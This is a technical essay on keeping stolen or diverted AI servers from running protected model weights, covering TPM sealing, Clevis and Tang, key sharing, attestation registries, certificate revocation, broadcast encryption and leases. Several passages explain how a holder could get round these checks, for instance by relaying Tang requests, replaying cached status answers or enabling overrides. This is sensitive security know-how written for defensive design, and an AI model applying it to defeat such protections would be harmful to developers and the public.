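1. The machine calculates its storage key from the chip secret, the software measurement and the version number.
2. Another machine has a different chip secret, so the same calculation there gives a different storage key and the file stays closed.
3. A stolen machine still has its chip secret, and the holder can start the same software at the same version.
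4. Nothing else goes into the calculation, including the address of the building, the name of the owner and the date.

The second premise implies that host binding works as advertised, because the encrypted file is useless on any other machine. The other three imply that a stolen machine calculates the same storage key as before the theft, so the model starts.

Ordinary disk encryption has the same weakness. The manual for OKD, a widely used system for running software across many servers, explains in *About disk encryption technology* that encryption tied to a TPM protects a disk if someone removes it and analyses it elsewhere. Red Hat's *Network-Bound Disk Encryption (NBDE)* adds that an attacker who steals the entire machine can get the data, because the machine decrypts its own disks when it powers on. That thief may also be able to read the files, whereas someone holding a protected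 AI server in isolation can only use the model.

The third premise can fail by accident. A hard knock may break the processor, and a thief who has to replace it can no longer open the sealed key. Developers can't rely on such accidents, but they have more control over the fourth premise because they can add an input that the holder doesn't have.

The simplest extra input is a PIN that somebody types at each restart, but it does little against a customer who diverts the machine, because the person typing it usually works for the customer. An input from elsewhere on the network needs no typing, and system administrators have used one for about a decade to protect servers against theft.

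### Site binding with Clevis and Tang

Companies encrypt server disks so that nobody can read a stolen or discarded one. But typing a password each time a server starts is impractical for a thousand servers, and storing the password on the server defeats the purpose of encryption. Red Hat's engineers therefore looked for a way to let a server unlock its disks only on the company's own network.

Their first tool, Deo, sent the encrypted disk key to a server, which decrypted it and sent it back. The server therefore learned the key, and the system depended on certificates, both of which Tweedale (2016) described as drawbacks in *Introduction to Tang and Clevis*. In the talk *Network Bound Encryption for Data-at-Rest Protection*, Red Hat engineer Nathaniel McCallum explained that he wanted to hide the key from the decryption server and do without an encrypted connection. This led to the McCallum-Relyea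 exchange, which Deo's replacement uses.

The replacement consists of Clevis, which runs on the machine with the encrypted disk, and Tang, which runs on another server at the site. Red Hat's *NBDE (Network-Bound Disk Encryption) Technology* recommends keeping Tang in a controlled environment, typically a private network inside a data centre. When the machine starts, Clevis contacts Tang and recovers the key that opens the disk. If Clevis cannot reach Tang, the machine does not start, and Clevis keeps trying until Tang is available again.

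Tang holds one private number and performs a single multiplication for anyone who asks. Unlike a key broker, it does not store any client's key.

### The McCallum-Relyea exchange

The exchange uses an elliptic curve, a set of points that a computer can add together and multiply by whole numbers. Multiplying a point is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the original point and the result. Capital letters here are points, and small letters are secret whole numbers. *G* is a fixed, public starting point.

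A toy version replaces the points with ordinary numbers modulo 101, so each step keeps only the remainder after division by 101. It uses *G* = 5, a server secret *s* = 7, a client secret *c* = 11 and a temporary secret *e* = 20.

| Step | Who calculates it | Formula | Toy calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server's public key | Tang | *S* = *sG* | 7 × 5 = 35 |
| Client's point | Clevis | *C* = *cG* | 11 × 5 = 55 |
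| Binding key | Clevis | *K* = *cS* | 11 × 35 = 385, which leaves 82 |
| Request, at each restart | Clevis | *X* = *C* + *eG* | 55 + 100 = 155, which leaves 54 |
| Reply | Tang | *Y* = *sX* | 7 × 54 = 378, which leaves 75 |
| Recovered key | Clevis | *K* = *Y* − *eS* | 75 − 94 = −19, which is 82 modulo 101 |

In the last row, *eS* is 20 × 35 = 700, which leaves 94. The toy numbers are not secure, because anyone who knows that *S* is 35 and *G* is 5 can divide 35 by 5 to find that *s* is 7.

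The client calculates *K* by itself only once, during setup. It uses *K* to encrypt the key that opens the disk, then erases *K* and its own secret *c*. The disk stores *S*, *C* and the encrypted disk key. Without *c*, the client cannot calculate *K* alone. According to Tang's documentation, only the server can reconstitute it.

The subtraction works because *Y* = *s*(*C* + *eG*) = *sC* + *eS*. Since *sC* = *scG* = *cS*, which is the original *K*, subtracting *eS* from *Y* leaves *K*.

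The temporary number *e* hides the client's point, *C*. Heinlein Support's *Network Bound Disk Encryption* (2018) shows that without *e*, the client would send *C* and Tang would return *sC*, which is the key *K*. In the toy version, the client would send 55 and Tang would return the key, 82, which any eavesdropper could read. Someone who had recorded only the 55 could also send it to Tang later and get the key.

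With the blinding, the client picks a new *e* each time. If *e* is 3 at the next restart, the request is 70 instead of 54 and the reply is 86. The client subtracts 4 and gets 82 again. Neither Tang nor an eavesdropper can link the two requests to the same machine. Because these messages reveal nothing useful, the client and Tang can exchange them over an unencrypted connection.

### What a thief still needs

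A thief who unplugs the server and takes it away has *S*, *C* and the encrypted files, but not *s*. In the toy version they could find *s* by division. With a real curve they would need access to Tang to decrypt the files, so the server can unlock itself only where it can reach Tang.

Anyone with access to Tang and a copy of the disk, which stores *C*, can choose a fresh *e* and recover *K* from any computer. By itself, Tang ties a disk to a network but not to a chip. This would weaken the protection of model weights, which must never leave protected memory. The developer would have to run the client inside the measured virtual machine and protect what it stores with a sealed key, so that recovering the model key required both the original processor and access to the site's network.

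Clevis already supports such combinations. Its plugins, called pins, include one for Tang, one for a TPM, and one that can require several pins at once.

Site binding has no effect on a server that stays on, since the server contacts Tang only when it unlocks the disk. It also fails if the thief takes the Tang server along with the machine. Tang's secret *s* is an ordinary file in a directory, and McCallum's Tang manual explains how administrators can copy that directory's contents to other servers. The "site" is in effect wherever someone has a copy of the file. A customer who moves its servers to a forbidden country can take the file there too, unless someone else runs Tang.

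The holder also does not have to take the Tang server if they can still reach it. Tang does not authenticate clients and relies on the surrounding network to keep strangers out. A thief who leaves a small computer plugged into the customer's network can relay the request and the reply, which are only a few hundred bytes. An employee could do the same. One successful exchange is enough to start the accelerator server, which can then run offline until the next power cut.

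After a theft, a key broker with an allow-list can refuse the stolen machine, but Tang cannot tell which machine sent a request, so the administrator has to change *s* for everyone. Suppose the administrator replaces 7 with 3 and deletes the old number. The stolen client sends 54, receives 61 and calculates 68, which decrypts nothing. Every other client would also get a wrong answer, so Red Hat advises moving all the remaining machines to the new key before deleting the old one. The thief may have access until this is done.

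### Splitting the key among several sites

The developer can spread the key across several sites so that taking the hardware from one site is not enough to recover the key. Clevis does this with Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a secret into *n* shares, any *t* of which can rebuild it.

Two-of-three sharing uses a straight line that starts at the secret. Suppose the secret is 42, again modulo 101. The computer picks a random slope, say 17, and calculates three shares, which are the heights of the line one, two and three steps from the start: 42 + 17 = 59, 42 + 34 = 76 and 42 + 51 = 93. Anyone with 59 and 93 can work out the slope, since (93 − 59) ÷ 2 = 17, and follow the line back to 42. Someone with only 59 can draw a line through that point to any starting value from 0 to 100, so a single share reveals nothing about the secret.

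Clevis encrypts each share so that a different Tang server has to help open it. If one server is at the customer's data centre, one at another company's building and one with the developer, a holder who seizes the data centre and its Tang server has one share and needs another. The customer can still restart its servers if one of the three locations is unreachable. With *t*-of-*n* sharing, the key survives the loss of *n* − *t* sites and stays protected if *t* − 1 are captured. Three-of-five sharing therefore tolerates the loss of two sites or the capture of two.

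A site counts as captured if the holder can still contact it, however far away it is, or if the holder is the government or administrator with authority over it. Three servers in three buildings give little protection if one employee can copy the files from all of them.

Administrators often use several Tang servers for the opposite purpose, to keep machines starting when a server breaks. In the deployments Red Hat describes for this, an existing client can unlock its disk as long as any one of its configured servers is available. This threshold of one makes theft easier, because a thief can take or contact whichever server is least protected. Copying the same secret to every server has the same result.

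The threshold also has to suit the customer. A classified facility with no outside link would need enough shares on its own premises to restart alone, so anyone who captured it would have enough shares too. A customer that can accept outside contact only at restarts could keep one share on the premises with Tang and have the developer's broker release another after attestation. Tang would then tie the server to the building's network, while the broker could refuse to release its share to a particular chip.

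### Tying attested machines to a known data centre

Tang helps a machine at the right site unlock encrypted data, but it does not prove to anyone else that the machine is there. Several groups have proposed ways to prove a machine's location, mainly because they worry about tampering. Rezabek and colleagues note that researchers have broken the protection of commercial processors by attaching equipment costing under 1,000 dollars to the memory connections. Chip makers exclude this attack from their security promises. It would be harder if customers could verify that a server was in a guarded data centre.

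In *Mind the Gap*, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) use the term Proof of Cloud for a cryptographic proof that a protected workload is running on hardware in a known provider's infrastructure. The chip maker vouches for the chip and the data-centre operator for the machine.

The most detailed design is Data Center Execution Assurance, by Rezabek and colleagues. It relies on a certificate that the cloud provider issues for the server's TPM. Both the TPM and Intel's TDX keep a record of the software that started the virtual machine, so the verifier asks for a signed report from each and compares the records. The comparison is meant to catch a "mix-and-match" attack, in which an operator runs the virtual machine on a server at home and borrows the TPM report of a server in a real data centre.

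When the verifier does not trust a rented server's main operating system, the design adds a stronger link between the TPM and the protected virtual machine. An Intel feature measures the host software as it starts, and the TPM releases a signing key only if the measurements match. The virtual machine then puts a hash of the corresponding public key in its attestation report, so the key for a TPM report from another server would not match the hash. Rezabek and colleagues proved the protocol secure in a formal model and built it on Google Cloud's Intel servers.

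The TPM is part of the server, so a thief who takes the whole machine also takes the TPM and its certificate. Rezabek and colleagues assume that the provider is honest about physical security and that someone clears the sensitive keys if the hardware leaves the protected location. These assumptions are reasonable for a guarded cloud data centre, but they can't be relied on when a server is stolen or diverted.

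Intel's own proposal, Platform Ownership Endorsements, is simpler. The owner of a data centre signs a statement that a particular platform identity belongs to it, and the verifier checks that this identity matches the one in the platform's attestation report. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, July 2026) sets out a draft format for these statements, published with the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body.

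The draft has no built-in way to withdraw a single endorsement, so the expiry date is the main limit on how long an outdated one stays valid. Intel's tool sets a lifetime of five years by default, and the example in the draft runs from 2 June 2026 to 2 June 2031. A thief who took that machine in October 2026 would have a valid endorsement naming its old owner for more than four and a half years. Bronk and colleagues urge issuers to keep lifetimes short and to consider renewing endorsements whenever Intel has platforms renew their certificates after a security fix.

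Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach acknowledge the same gap in both proposals. If a dishonest operator removes an endorsed machine from its building, the machine can keep producing valid proofs until the endorsement expires or the provider updates its records.

Google already runs a working version for its own cloud. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* explains how to use a tool that takes the platform identifier from an Intel report and looks it up in a public registry. The registry returns a location and the date when Google last provisioned the machine's attestation certificates, which are "us-central1" and 17 February 2026 in the sample entry. A second check ties the report to the customer's own virtual machine. In the sample output, the tool confirms that a registry entry exists but leaves the customer to judge its date. A broker could refuse a machine whose date is too old.

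Flashbots, a company that runs protected services for cryptocurrency markets, has added Google's check to its verification software. It would have preferred Intel's approach, which any hosting company could adopt, but Google's was available immediately.

Some smaller hosting companies and software firms have formed the Proof of Cloud Alliance to maintain a shared database of machines. According to iExec's *Proof of Cloud*, a group of independent members must all approve a machine before it enters the public registry. zkVerify (2025), a member, described an enrolment session in which participants used prepared scripts, sent the machines random challenges and cross-checked one another's results, and said a sixth machine would follow within weeks. Such a session can establish where a machine was that day, but someone has to repeat it to learn whether the machine has moved.

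These schemes identify a processor and its server but not the GPUs, so a broker would need to combine them with host binding. They are also designed mainly for Intel processors. Data Center Execution Assurance cannot yet run on AMD's processors, which lack the registers that record software loaded after launch. NVIDIA's test build for customer-run models uses AMD processors, so none of the Intel-based schemes cover it.

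Data-centre binding can still limit the holder of a captured site to the endorsed machines already there. If the release policy requires an endorsement signed by someone outside the site, the captured broker will refuse machines that the holder buys later. But an endorsement is a signed inventory record, so it cannot show that an endorsed machine has since left the building.

### The cost of keeping bindings up to date

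A binding breaks when the hardware it depends on is replaced, which happens often in data centres. A replacement GPU has a new identifier, which somebody must add to the allow-list before the server can restart. If a customer has 1,000 eight-GPU servers and replaces 5 per cent of its GPUs each year, it would need 400 changes to the list annually, more than one a day. Requiring the developer to approve each change would delay repairs, but letting customers approve changes alone would allow a dishonest customer to add GPUs the developer would have rejected.

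A new processor cannot open a key sealed by the old one, and a software update changes the measurement, so in either case the server has to obtain the model key again and seal a new copy. The software maker can avoid some of this by sealing to a signed family of versions, but this requires trusting whoever signs them. A cloud provider may also restart a customer's virtual machine on a different host, where a key sealed on the first host will not open. Google's instructions set up the test machine to stop during host maintenance instead of moving while it runs.

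A factory reset gives the platform a new identity, so Intel's old endorsements no longer match it and need replacing. Bronk and colleagues recommend resetting a machine when it changes owners, because the reset cancels the old endorsements. A thief would have no reason to do this. An honest operator who resets a server for a repair has to get a new endorsement before the server passes the check again.

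To change a site's secret in Tang, the administrator generates a new key, rebinds every client to it and then deletes the old one. Red Hat warns that doing this by hand is prone to error. If someone deletes the old key too early, any client that has not moved to the new one can unlock its disk automatically only through another Tang server. Setting up a machine with several Tang servers also requires each server to be reachable, or a copy of its public key to be available.

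Customers who fear such a lockout keep a way around it. For planned network outages, Red Hat suggests revealing the disk passphrase to an operator on site and changing the keys afterwards. An AI customer would want a similar option for a server that has to restart during an emergency. But a recovery key that works without access to the site could also help a thief, so the developer has to decide who holds it and whether the software should accept it at all.

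## Revocation lists

Unlike an allow-list, which names the machines that may have the model key, a revocation list names those that may no longer have it, and every other genuine machine stays acceptable. Chip makers already publish revocation information for the certificates their chips use in attestation. After a theft, a developer can ask the chip maker to revoke the stolen chip's certificate, or can set its own key broker to refuse the chip.

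### Who checks whether a certificate is still good

An issuer cannot take back copies of a certificate, so it publishes a certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed file of the serial numbers of certificates it has withdrawn before they expired. The list gives its issue date and a "next update" date, after which verifiers should fetch a newer list. A verifier downloads the list and checks whether it includes any of the certificates that support the evidence it is checking.

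The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) replaces the download with a query. The verifier sends a certificate's serial number, and the issuer's server returns a signed response giving the certificate's status. The response is usually fresher than a downloaded list, but the verifier has to reach the server when it checks the certificate.

Revocation matters more for chips than for websites because website certificates expire within months. Intel (2026) published a sample attestation result for NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs in which the GPU's own certificates expire on 31 December 9999 and those for its driver and firmware expire in late 2027. A stolen GPU can therefore prove its identity indefinitely unless NVIDIA revokes its certificate.

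The verifier looks up the chip's certificate when it checks the evidence, and the key broker uses the result to decide whether to release the key. The chip receives no message, so revocation affects only a server that needs a new key release.

| Situation | Who checks for revocation | Result for a revoked server |
|---|---|---|
| **Running server** | Nobody | Keeps running |
| **Emptied server** | The verifier, when the server requests the key | The broker refuses it |
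| **Self-unlocking server** | Nobody | Restarts freely |
| **Captured site** | The site's own verifier, using the site's copy of the list | Restarts until the copy expires, or for longer if the holder can change the settings |

A running server would have to go through the check again only if its permission expired at a set time, as it does under a lease.

The refusal applies only to the revoked machine, so if the key is bound to a class of chips, the developer must also revoke the customer's credentials at the broker.

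### NVIDIA's certificate status service

NVIDIA runs an OCSP service that reports the status of its device certificates as good, revoked or unknown, according to NVIDIA's *API Documentation*. The sample response there, dated 11 September 2024, is valid for 24 hours. "Good" means only that NVIDIA has not revoked the certificate, so a stolen GPU's certificate remains "good" until someone reports the theft and NVIDIA revokes the certificate.

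A query may include a nonce, which the server copies into its signed answer. NVIDIA's sample query leaves it out. When the verifier runs inside the customer's virtual machine, its queries pass through the holder's network. Without a nonce, the holder could save a "good" answer just before the revocation and replay it until it expires.

NVIDIA reports the result of the nonce comparison as a separate claim, along with the certificate's status, expiry date and any revocation reason. It does this for three sets of certificates, covering the GPU, its driver and its startup firmware. A broker can therefore refuse any answer about the GPU's certificate that lacks a matching nonce.

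If the GPU's certificate is revoked, NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using the device and replace it. If a driver or firmware certificate is revoked, the user has to switch to a version that is still valid.

Certificate issuers can also suspend a certificate instead of cancelling it, by giving "certificate hold" as the reason, and can lift the hold later. If a server went missing in transit, NVIDIA could suspend its GPUs' certificates while the owner looked for it and restore them if it turned up.

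NVIDIA adds a warning to the attestation result when it finds a certificate on hold. Its verification software also has a setting that lets a machine pass when the certificates for its driver or firmware reference values are on hold. The setting is off by default, according to a copy of the software's instructions hosted by the security company Socket. A developer who wants to use holds for missing GPUs should write the broker's policy to check for the warning and the revocation reason, and test that a suspended GPU fails.

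The developer cannot place the hold itself. NVIDIA (2023) lists a "Report Compromise" page on its device-identity site, but a stolen GPU is not compromised in the usual sense, since its private key is still secret. Revocation would also stop the GPU from attesting to anyone, including an innocent later buyer. NVIDIA might reasonably hesitate to revoke a GPU's certificate over a dispute between a developer and a customer about where a server should be.

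### Failed queries and cached lists

A verifier that cannot get a revocation status must either reject the machine or proceed without the check. NVIDIA's remote attestation service rejects the machine, returning a documented error code and an empty set of claims when the status query fails. Intel's attestation service checks Intel processors and forwards GPU evidence to NVIDIA. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel's service issues no token, so a broker that requires one cannot release the key.

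This is the safe choice, but it means an outage at NVIDIA can keep honest customers from restarting their servers. Intel's local GPU verifier, like NVIDIA's, still depends on NVIDIA for reference data, and Intel was improving the verifier's error handling as of June 2026.

Most web browsers loaded a site even if they could not check its certificate for revocation through an OCSP query, because otherwise a broken status server would have made working websites unreachable. An attacker who could block the query could therefore hide the revocation. An on-site verifier that worked this way would let a holder avoid revocation by unplugging the verifier's network cable.

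Sites without an outside connection need a stored copy of the revocation data. NVIDIA's Trust Outpost keeps one for GPUs. A stored response cannot contain a fresh nonce from the verifier, so the site has to use the response's date to judge whether it is current.

For AMD processors, Anjuna's key manager stores AMD's revocation list and checks it at every attestation. An administrator downloads the list on a connected computer and loads it into the key manager, which rejects a list if AMD did not sign it, if it is older than the one already stored, or if its next-update date has passed. Attestation fails if the key manager has no current list.

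By default, the key manager discards a list after 24 hours. This is impractical for an offline site, so Anjuna lets the administrator set a longer limit, or remove the limit and rely on AMD's next-update date. An emergency override can also suspend revocation checking.

These settings help an honest administrator, but on a captured site the holder may control them. The holder can then stop updating the list, remove the 24-hour limit, and turn on the override when the list expires, without forging a list or going back to an older one.

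The developer can prevent this by fixing the age limit inside the measured software and removing the override. The holder then has to bring in a new list periodically to keep restarting servers. AMD publishes its lists openly, so this is easy unless the new list revokes the site's own certificates. In that case, the broker stops releasing keys when the old list expires, provided the software can determine the date.

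### How long a revocation takes

Even when everyone follows the rules, a revoked server can still get a key for a while. The longest delay is:

*delay = time to notice the loss + time to publish the revocation + cache lifetime*

The full cache lifetime counts because a verifier may have fetched its copy of the list just before the issuer published the revocation. The table uses invented but plausible numbers.

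| Case | Notice | Publish | Cache | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary, verifier online | 12 hours | 36 hours | 24 hours | 3 days |
| Burglary, offline verifier with a 30-day list | 12 hours | 36 hours | 30 days | 32 days |
| Customer secretly moves the server, inspections every 90 days | 90 days | 36 hours | 24 hours | 92.5 days |

Cutting the cache lifetime from 24 hours to one hour shortens the delay by almost a third in the first case but by only about 1 per cent in the last. A developer who worries mainly about diversion would gain more from frequent inspections than from a shorter cache lifetime.

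A developer who runs the broker can also refuse the stolen server as soon as it learns of the theft, without waiting for the chip maker or for any cache to expire. This removes most of the delay after a burglary, but the 12 hours before anyone notices remain, and a thief who has prepared a network connection needs only a few minutes to request the key.

### Revoking a chip, a software version or a single key grant

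A developer can revoke a single key grant, which is the broker's permission for one server to receive one model key. Unlike revocation by the chip maker, this does not affect the server's ability to run other companies' software, and the developer can reverse it in a moment, so it is the best first response to a theft.

The broker can withdraw a single server's grant only if it can recognise that server. Protecting the model key with a separate wrapping key for each server or customer also helps, because disabling a wrapping key shared by all customers locks all of them out at their next restart.

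Revoking a chip's certificate is slower and affects more people, but it works at every broker that checks the revocation list, so it would stop a thief from using the stolen machine to request a different developer's model.

Revoking a software version is meant to address flaws in that version. It blocks every machine running the version, including those of honest customers, until they update. It is a poor way to stop a thief, who can usually install the approved update too. It may still be urgent, because a flaw in the protected environment could let someone holding the hardware read the weights.

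### How slowly trust in Intel SGX was withdrawn

The best measurements of slow revocation come from Intel's SGX. When researchers find a serious flaw in SGX, Intel releases new microcode, the low-level code that controls the processor. Later it changes its attestation service so that machines without the fix no longer count as fully trusted. Many of these machines could regain trusted status only through a BIOS update containing the fix, which the motherboard or computer maker supplied and the owner usually had to install by hand.

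In *SoK*, better known as SGX.Fail, Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues measured how long the BIOS updates took. They collected every BIOS update they could find from six manufacturers and extracted about 173,000 microcode updates, about 5,300 of which were the first fix for a particular flaw on a particular product.

The typical manufacturer had fixes for half its products 52 days after a flaw became public. HP took 25 days and Lenovo 125. These figures understate the delay because they exclude products that never received a fix and measure when an update was available, not when owners installed it. Microsoft released fixes for three of the six flaws through Windows within a week, but Windows loads microcode too late in startup to restore the machine's trusted status.

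Intel had a reason to wait before withdrawing trust, because doing so on the day a flaw became public would have locked out owners who had no way to fix their machines. In August 2022 researchers and Intel disclosed two groups of flaws that could leak protected data, but van Schaik and colleagues found that affected machines were still fully trusted two months later. Intel planned to withdraw that status by March 2023. After the researchers contacted Intel, it moved the date up to November 2022 for some machines and January 2023 for popular servers and desktops.

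The delay affected Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its transactions private by processing them inside SGX. All of its approved machines shared one master secret, and van Schaik and colleagues showed that someone with a vulnerable but still trusted machine could join the network and extract the secret.

The network's developers first blocked new machines from joining, but this did not affect machines that already had the secret. They then generated a new secret. Van Schaik and colleagues concluded that users should assume earlier transactions were no longer private, because changing the secret could not protect data encrypted under the old one.

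Some causes of delay have since become less serious. Intel now lets the operating system install a security update and raise the processor's reported version number without a BIOS update, although only for its newer attestation method. It has also shown that it can revoke a single leaked key fairly quickly.

In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail and ran a bot that used a genuine Intel key to produce fake attestations. Intel updated its revocation lists and asked verifiers to use a copy fetched after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November, about two weeks after the researchers went public. Revoking one key affects almost nobody else, so it is easier than withdrawing trust from a whole generation of unpatched machines.

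Intel's notice also warned about old revocation lists. The sample verification tool that the researchers supplied with the bot used a stored copy of the list, so anyone who relied on the tool would continue to accept the fake attestations after Intel had revoked the key.

### Revocation by re-encryption

Secret Network's developers revoked access without a list by replacing the network's master secret. They stopped using the old secret for new data and gave the new one only to machines they still trusted. A model developer can likewise use a new key for each new version of its model. The difficulty is getting the new key to thousands of legitimate machines, some of them offline, without giving it to the stolen ones.

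Cryptographers call the solution broadcast encryption, because the sender can give everyone the same file. *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, 2001) describes an efficient version for devices that cannot receive updates, such as a DVD player with no network connection. Each device gets its keys when it is made and never has to change them. An offline AI server similarly cannot receive updates over a network.

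The sender encrypts the content once with a fresh key, then encrypts that key separately for each of several groups of devices. Together, the groups include every device except the revoked ones. For a model, the content is the weights and the fresh key is the model key. The weights may be hundreds of gigabytes, but only the short list of encrypted copies of the key at the front of the file depends on which chips the developer has revoked.

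### A small example with eight chips

Suppose there are eight chips, numbered 1 to 8. The developer groups them into pairs, the pairs into blocks of four, and those into one block of eight. In the simpler of the two methods that Naor and colleagues describe, each chip, pair and block has its own key. Chip 3 stores four keys: its own and the keys for chips 3–4, chips 1–4 and all eight chips.

To exclude chip 3, the developer wraps the model key three times, once for chip 4, once for chips 1–2 and once for chips 5–8. Every chip except chip 3 can unwrap one of these copies.

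In the better method, called subset difference, each group contains every chip in one block except those in a smaller block inside it. All eight chips except chip 3 form one such group, so the developer needs only one wrapped key to exclude chip 3. Excluding both chip 1 and chip 3 takes three, one each for chip 2, chip 4 and chips 5–8. In general, excluding *r* chips takes at most 2*r* − 1 wrapped keys, however many chips there are.

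This method creates far too many groups for a chip to store a key for each, so the chip stores a few starting values and uses a one-way function to calculate the keys it needs. The developer chooses the starting values so that no chip can calculate the key for a group that excludes it.

Each chip stores one starting value for its block of two chips, two for its block of four, three for its block of eight, and so on. It also stores one key for releases that exclude no chips. With eight chips, each chip therefore stores 1 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 7 values.

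### The same calculation for 131,072 chips

A developer with 131,072 approved chips needs 17 levels of blocks, because 2¹⁷ is 131,072. For a case where 72 of the chips have been stolen, the table compares the two methods with the alternative of wrapping the key separately for each remaining chip.

| Method | Wrapped keys for each new model | Keys stored on each chip |
|---|---|---|
| Wrap separately for each chip | 131,000 | 1 |
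| A key for every block | About 780 at most | 18 |
| Subset difference | 143 at most | 154 |

The 143 is 2 × 72 − 1. The 154 is 153, the sum of the numbers from 1 to 17, plus one key for releases that exclude nobody. Naor and colleagues' rounded formula, half the square of the number of levels (17), gives about 145.

With 16-byte keys, the 143 wrapped keys take up about 2.3 kilobytes and the stored keys about 2.5 kilobytes. Opening the file takes at most 17 applications of the one-way function and one decryption. Naor and colleagues found that each revoked device requires 1.38 wrapped keys on average, so the developer would typically need about 99.

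The 72 stolen chips might be one Vera Rubin rack, which contains 72 GPUs. If the developer assigned each rack its own block of 128 places in advance, it could exclude a stolen rack with one wrapped key. This would leave 56 places in each block empty, so 131,072 places would hold only 1,024 racks, or 73,728 GPUs.

Naor and colleagues also proved that revoked devices cannot open a new file even if their owners pool all their keys. Some earlier schemes were safe only if the number of cooperating devices stayed below a limit chosen in advance.

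A developer could not use the method immediately, because NVIDIA's device certificates let a GPU prove its identity but don't give it a set of decryption keys for files like these. Before any theft, the developer would have to install the keys in each machine's protected environment and seal them to the hardware.

### What video discs show about files already sold

Blu-ray discs have used this method for years. Bhattacherjee and Sarkar's *An Analysis of the Naor-Naor-Lotspiech Subset Difference Algorithm* attributes the method's popularity to its use in AACS, the copy-protection standard for video discs. In the specification, AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System* (2019), each player has a set of device keys, and each disc carries a Media Key Block, the equivalent of the list of wrapped keys.

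If someone extracts the keys from a player, AACS LA, the body that runs the system, can leave that player out of the Media Key Blocks on later discs, so it can't decrypt new films. New discs also carry updated lists of revoked disc drives, so even a player that has never been online gets them when its owner plays a recent film.

AACS LA could not do the same for discs that people had already bought. In 2007 hackers published a key that opened the films on sale at the time. AACS LA changed the Media Key Block on later discs so that the key no longer worked on them, but it still opened the older discs.

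The same would apply to AI models. If a developer excludes a stolen server from the next version of its model, the thief can download the new file but cannot open it. The thief can still open the version that was on the server when it was stolen, because that version's wrapped keys include one for the server. The developer can encrypt the old version again with a new key, but the thief still has the original file.

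Broadcast encryption also makes an emptied server easier to use after a theft. The server can restart without a key broker, because its stored keys and the wrapped keys in the file are enough to recover the model key for any version it was allowed to have. Keeping part of each model key at the broker would prevent this, but that would not work for customers without an outside connection.

Excluding a stolen machine from new versions is more useful the sooner the old version becomes outdated. A thief who wants the best available model loses access to it at the next release, but one who needs a model only for a fixed task, such as sorting intercepted messages, may be able to use the old version for years.

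## Required online check-ins

A server that has already loaded the model does not need to check a revocation list to keep running it. The developer can require check-ins by granting the model key for a limited time. The software in the protected environment then has to contact a renewal service before the time runs out, and it stops running the model if no renewal arrives.

A permission that expires unless the machine renews it online is a lease. A revocation takes effect only when the message reaches the machine, so whoever holds the machine can defeat it by unplugging the network cable. Unplugging the cable also blocks renewals, so a leased machine stops working when its lease runs out.

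CNN reported in May 2022 that thieves who had shipped farm machinery from occupied Melitopol, in Ukraine, to Chechnya could not start it because it had been locked remotely. Such a lock works only if the machine can still receive the command. If the machines had needed a weekly online renewal to keep working, cutting them off from the network would not have helped the thieves.

### Leases in file systems

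Gray and Cheriton introduced the idea in *Leases* (1989) to keep copies of shared files current. Workstations stored copies of files from a central server to avoid fetching them repeatedly, but a copy went out of date when someone changed the original. Under a lease, the server promised not to change a file for a set time without the workstation's approval.

In their example, a workstation gets a ten-second lease on a program. If someone runs the program again five seconds later, the workstation uses its own copy without contacting the server. After ten seconds, it has to check with the server. If someone wants to install a new version in the meantime, the server asks each workstation with a lease to approve the change. If a workstation doesn't answer, the server waits for the lease to expire before making the change.

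When a server goes missing, the developer knows it has stopped once the longest lease the developer has granted runs out, provided the software enforces the lease correctly. The developer does not need to find the server or get a message to it.

Gray and Cheriton contrast leases with the later version of the Andrew file system, which in effect granted permission forever and relied on the server to announce changes. If an announcement failed to arrive, a workstation could keep using an outdated file, so Andrew's workstations also checked with the server every ten minutes. Certificate revocation has the same weakness, and a running AI server has no equivalent of the ten-minute check.

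Gray and Cheriton's guarantee covers crashes, lost messages and broken networks, but not machines that misbehave or whose clocks run wrong. A thief has reason to cause both of these failures. The measured software has to enforce the lease against the person who controls the machine, and it can do so only if that person can't alter the software or slow the clock it relies on. How an isolated chip can measure time is a separate problem.

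Even with an accurate clock, the software should count each lease from when it requests the renewal, because the holder can delay the server's reply. Gray and Cheriton shorten each lease by the time the reply takes to arrive, plus an allowance for differences between clocks. In their system the delay is a few milliseconds, but the holder of a stolen accelerator can make it as long as they like. Suppose the software requests a 24-hour renewal at noon and the holder withholds the reply until 10 p.m. The model would run until 10 p.m. the next day if the lease started when the reply arrived, but only until noon that day if it started at the request. The reply also has to repeat a nonce from the request, so that the holder can't reuse old renewals.

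### An outage and a theft give the same time

Suppose the server renews its lease every *r* hours and each renewal lasts *L* hours. When the connection breaks, the last renewal took place between 0 and *r* hours earlier, so the time left is:

*between L − r and L hours*

If a server renews a 24-hour lease every 8 hours, the model keeps running for 16 to 24 hours after the server is disconnected. For example, if the server last renewed at 6 a.m. and someone cuts the cable at 1 p.m., the model stops at 6 a.m. the next day, 17 hours later.

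The software responds the same way whether a storm brings down the customer's connection or a thief unplugs it. If the developer gives customers more time to repair a connection, a thief also gets more time to use the model.

Renewals produce network traffic, so a thief can watch for one and cut the connection just after it, which gives the thief the full 24 hours. An accidental outage might start just before a renewal, so the customer can count on only 16 hours. The developer should therefore plan for an exposure window of *L*, while the customer should plan for outages of *L* − *r*.

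More frequent renewals narrow this gap. A customer that renews every *r* hours and must keep running through an outage of *D* hours needs a lease of *D* + *r* hours. For a 16-hour outage, renewing every 8 hours requires a 24-hour lease, renewing hourly requires 17 hours, and renewing every ten minutes requires 16 hours and 10 minutes. The thief's maximum time falls towards 16 hours but never below it.

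Frequent renewals put little load on the developer's check-in service. If 10,000 servers renew every 20 minutes, the service handles about eight requests a second. Gray and Cheriton found that short leases put little load on file servers too. In their measurements, a ten-second lease cut checking traffic to a tenth of what it would be with no lease, and total server traffic was only 4.5 per cent higher than with permission that never expired.

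A ten-second lease was practical for files because a workstation needs only one short exchange with the file server after its lease expires. An expired model lease interrupts the customer's business for as long as the network is down. When the connection returns, the customer's server has to attest again and reload the weights. Reloading 800 gigabytes at 5 gigabytes a second takes less than three minutes, so most of the downtime is the wait for the connection.

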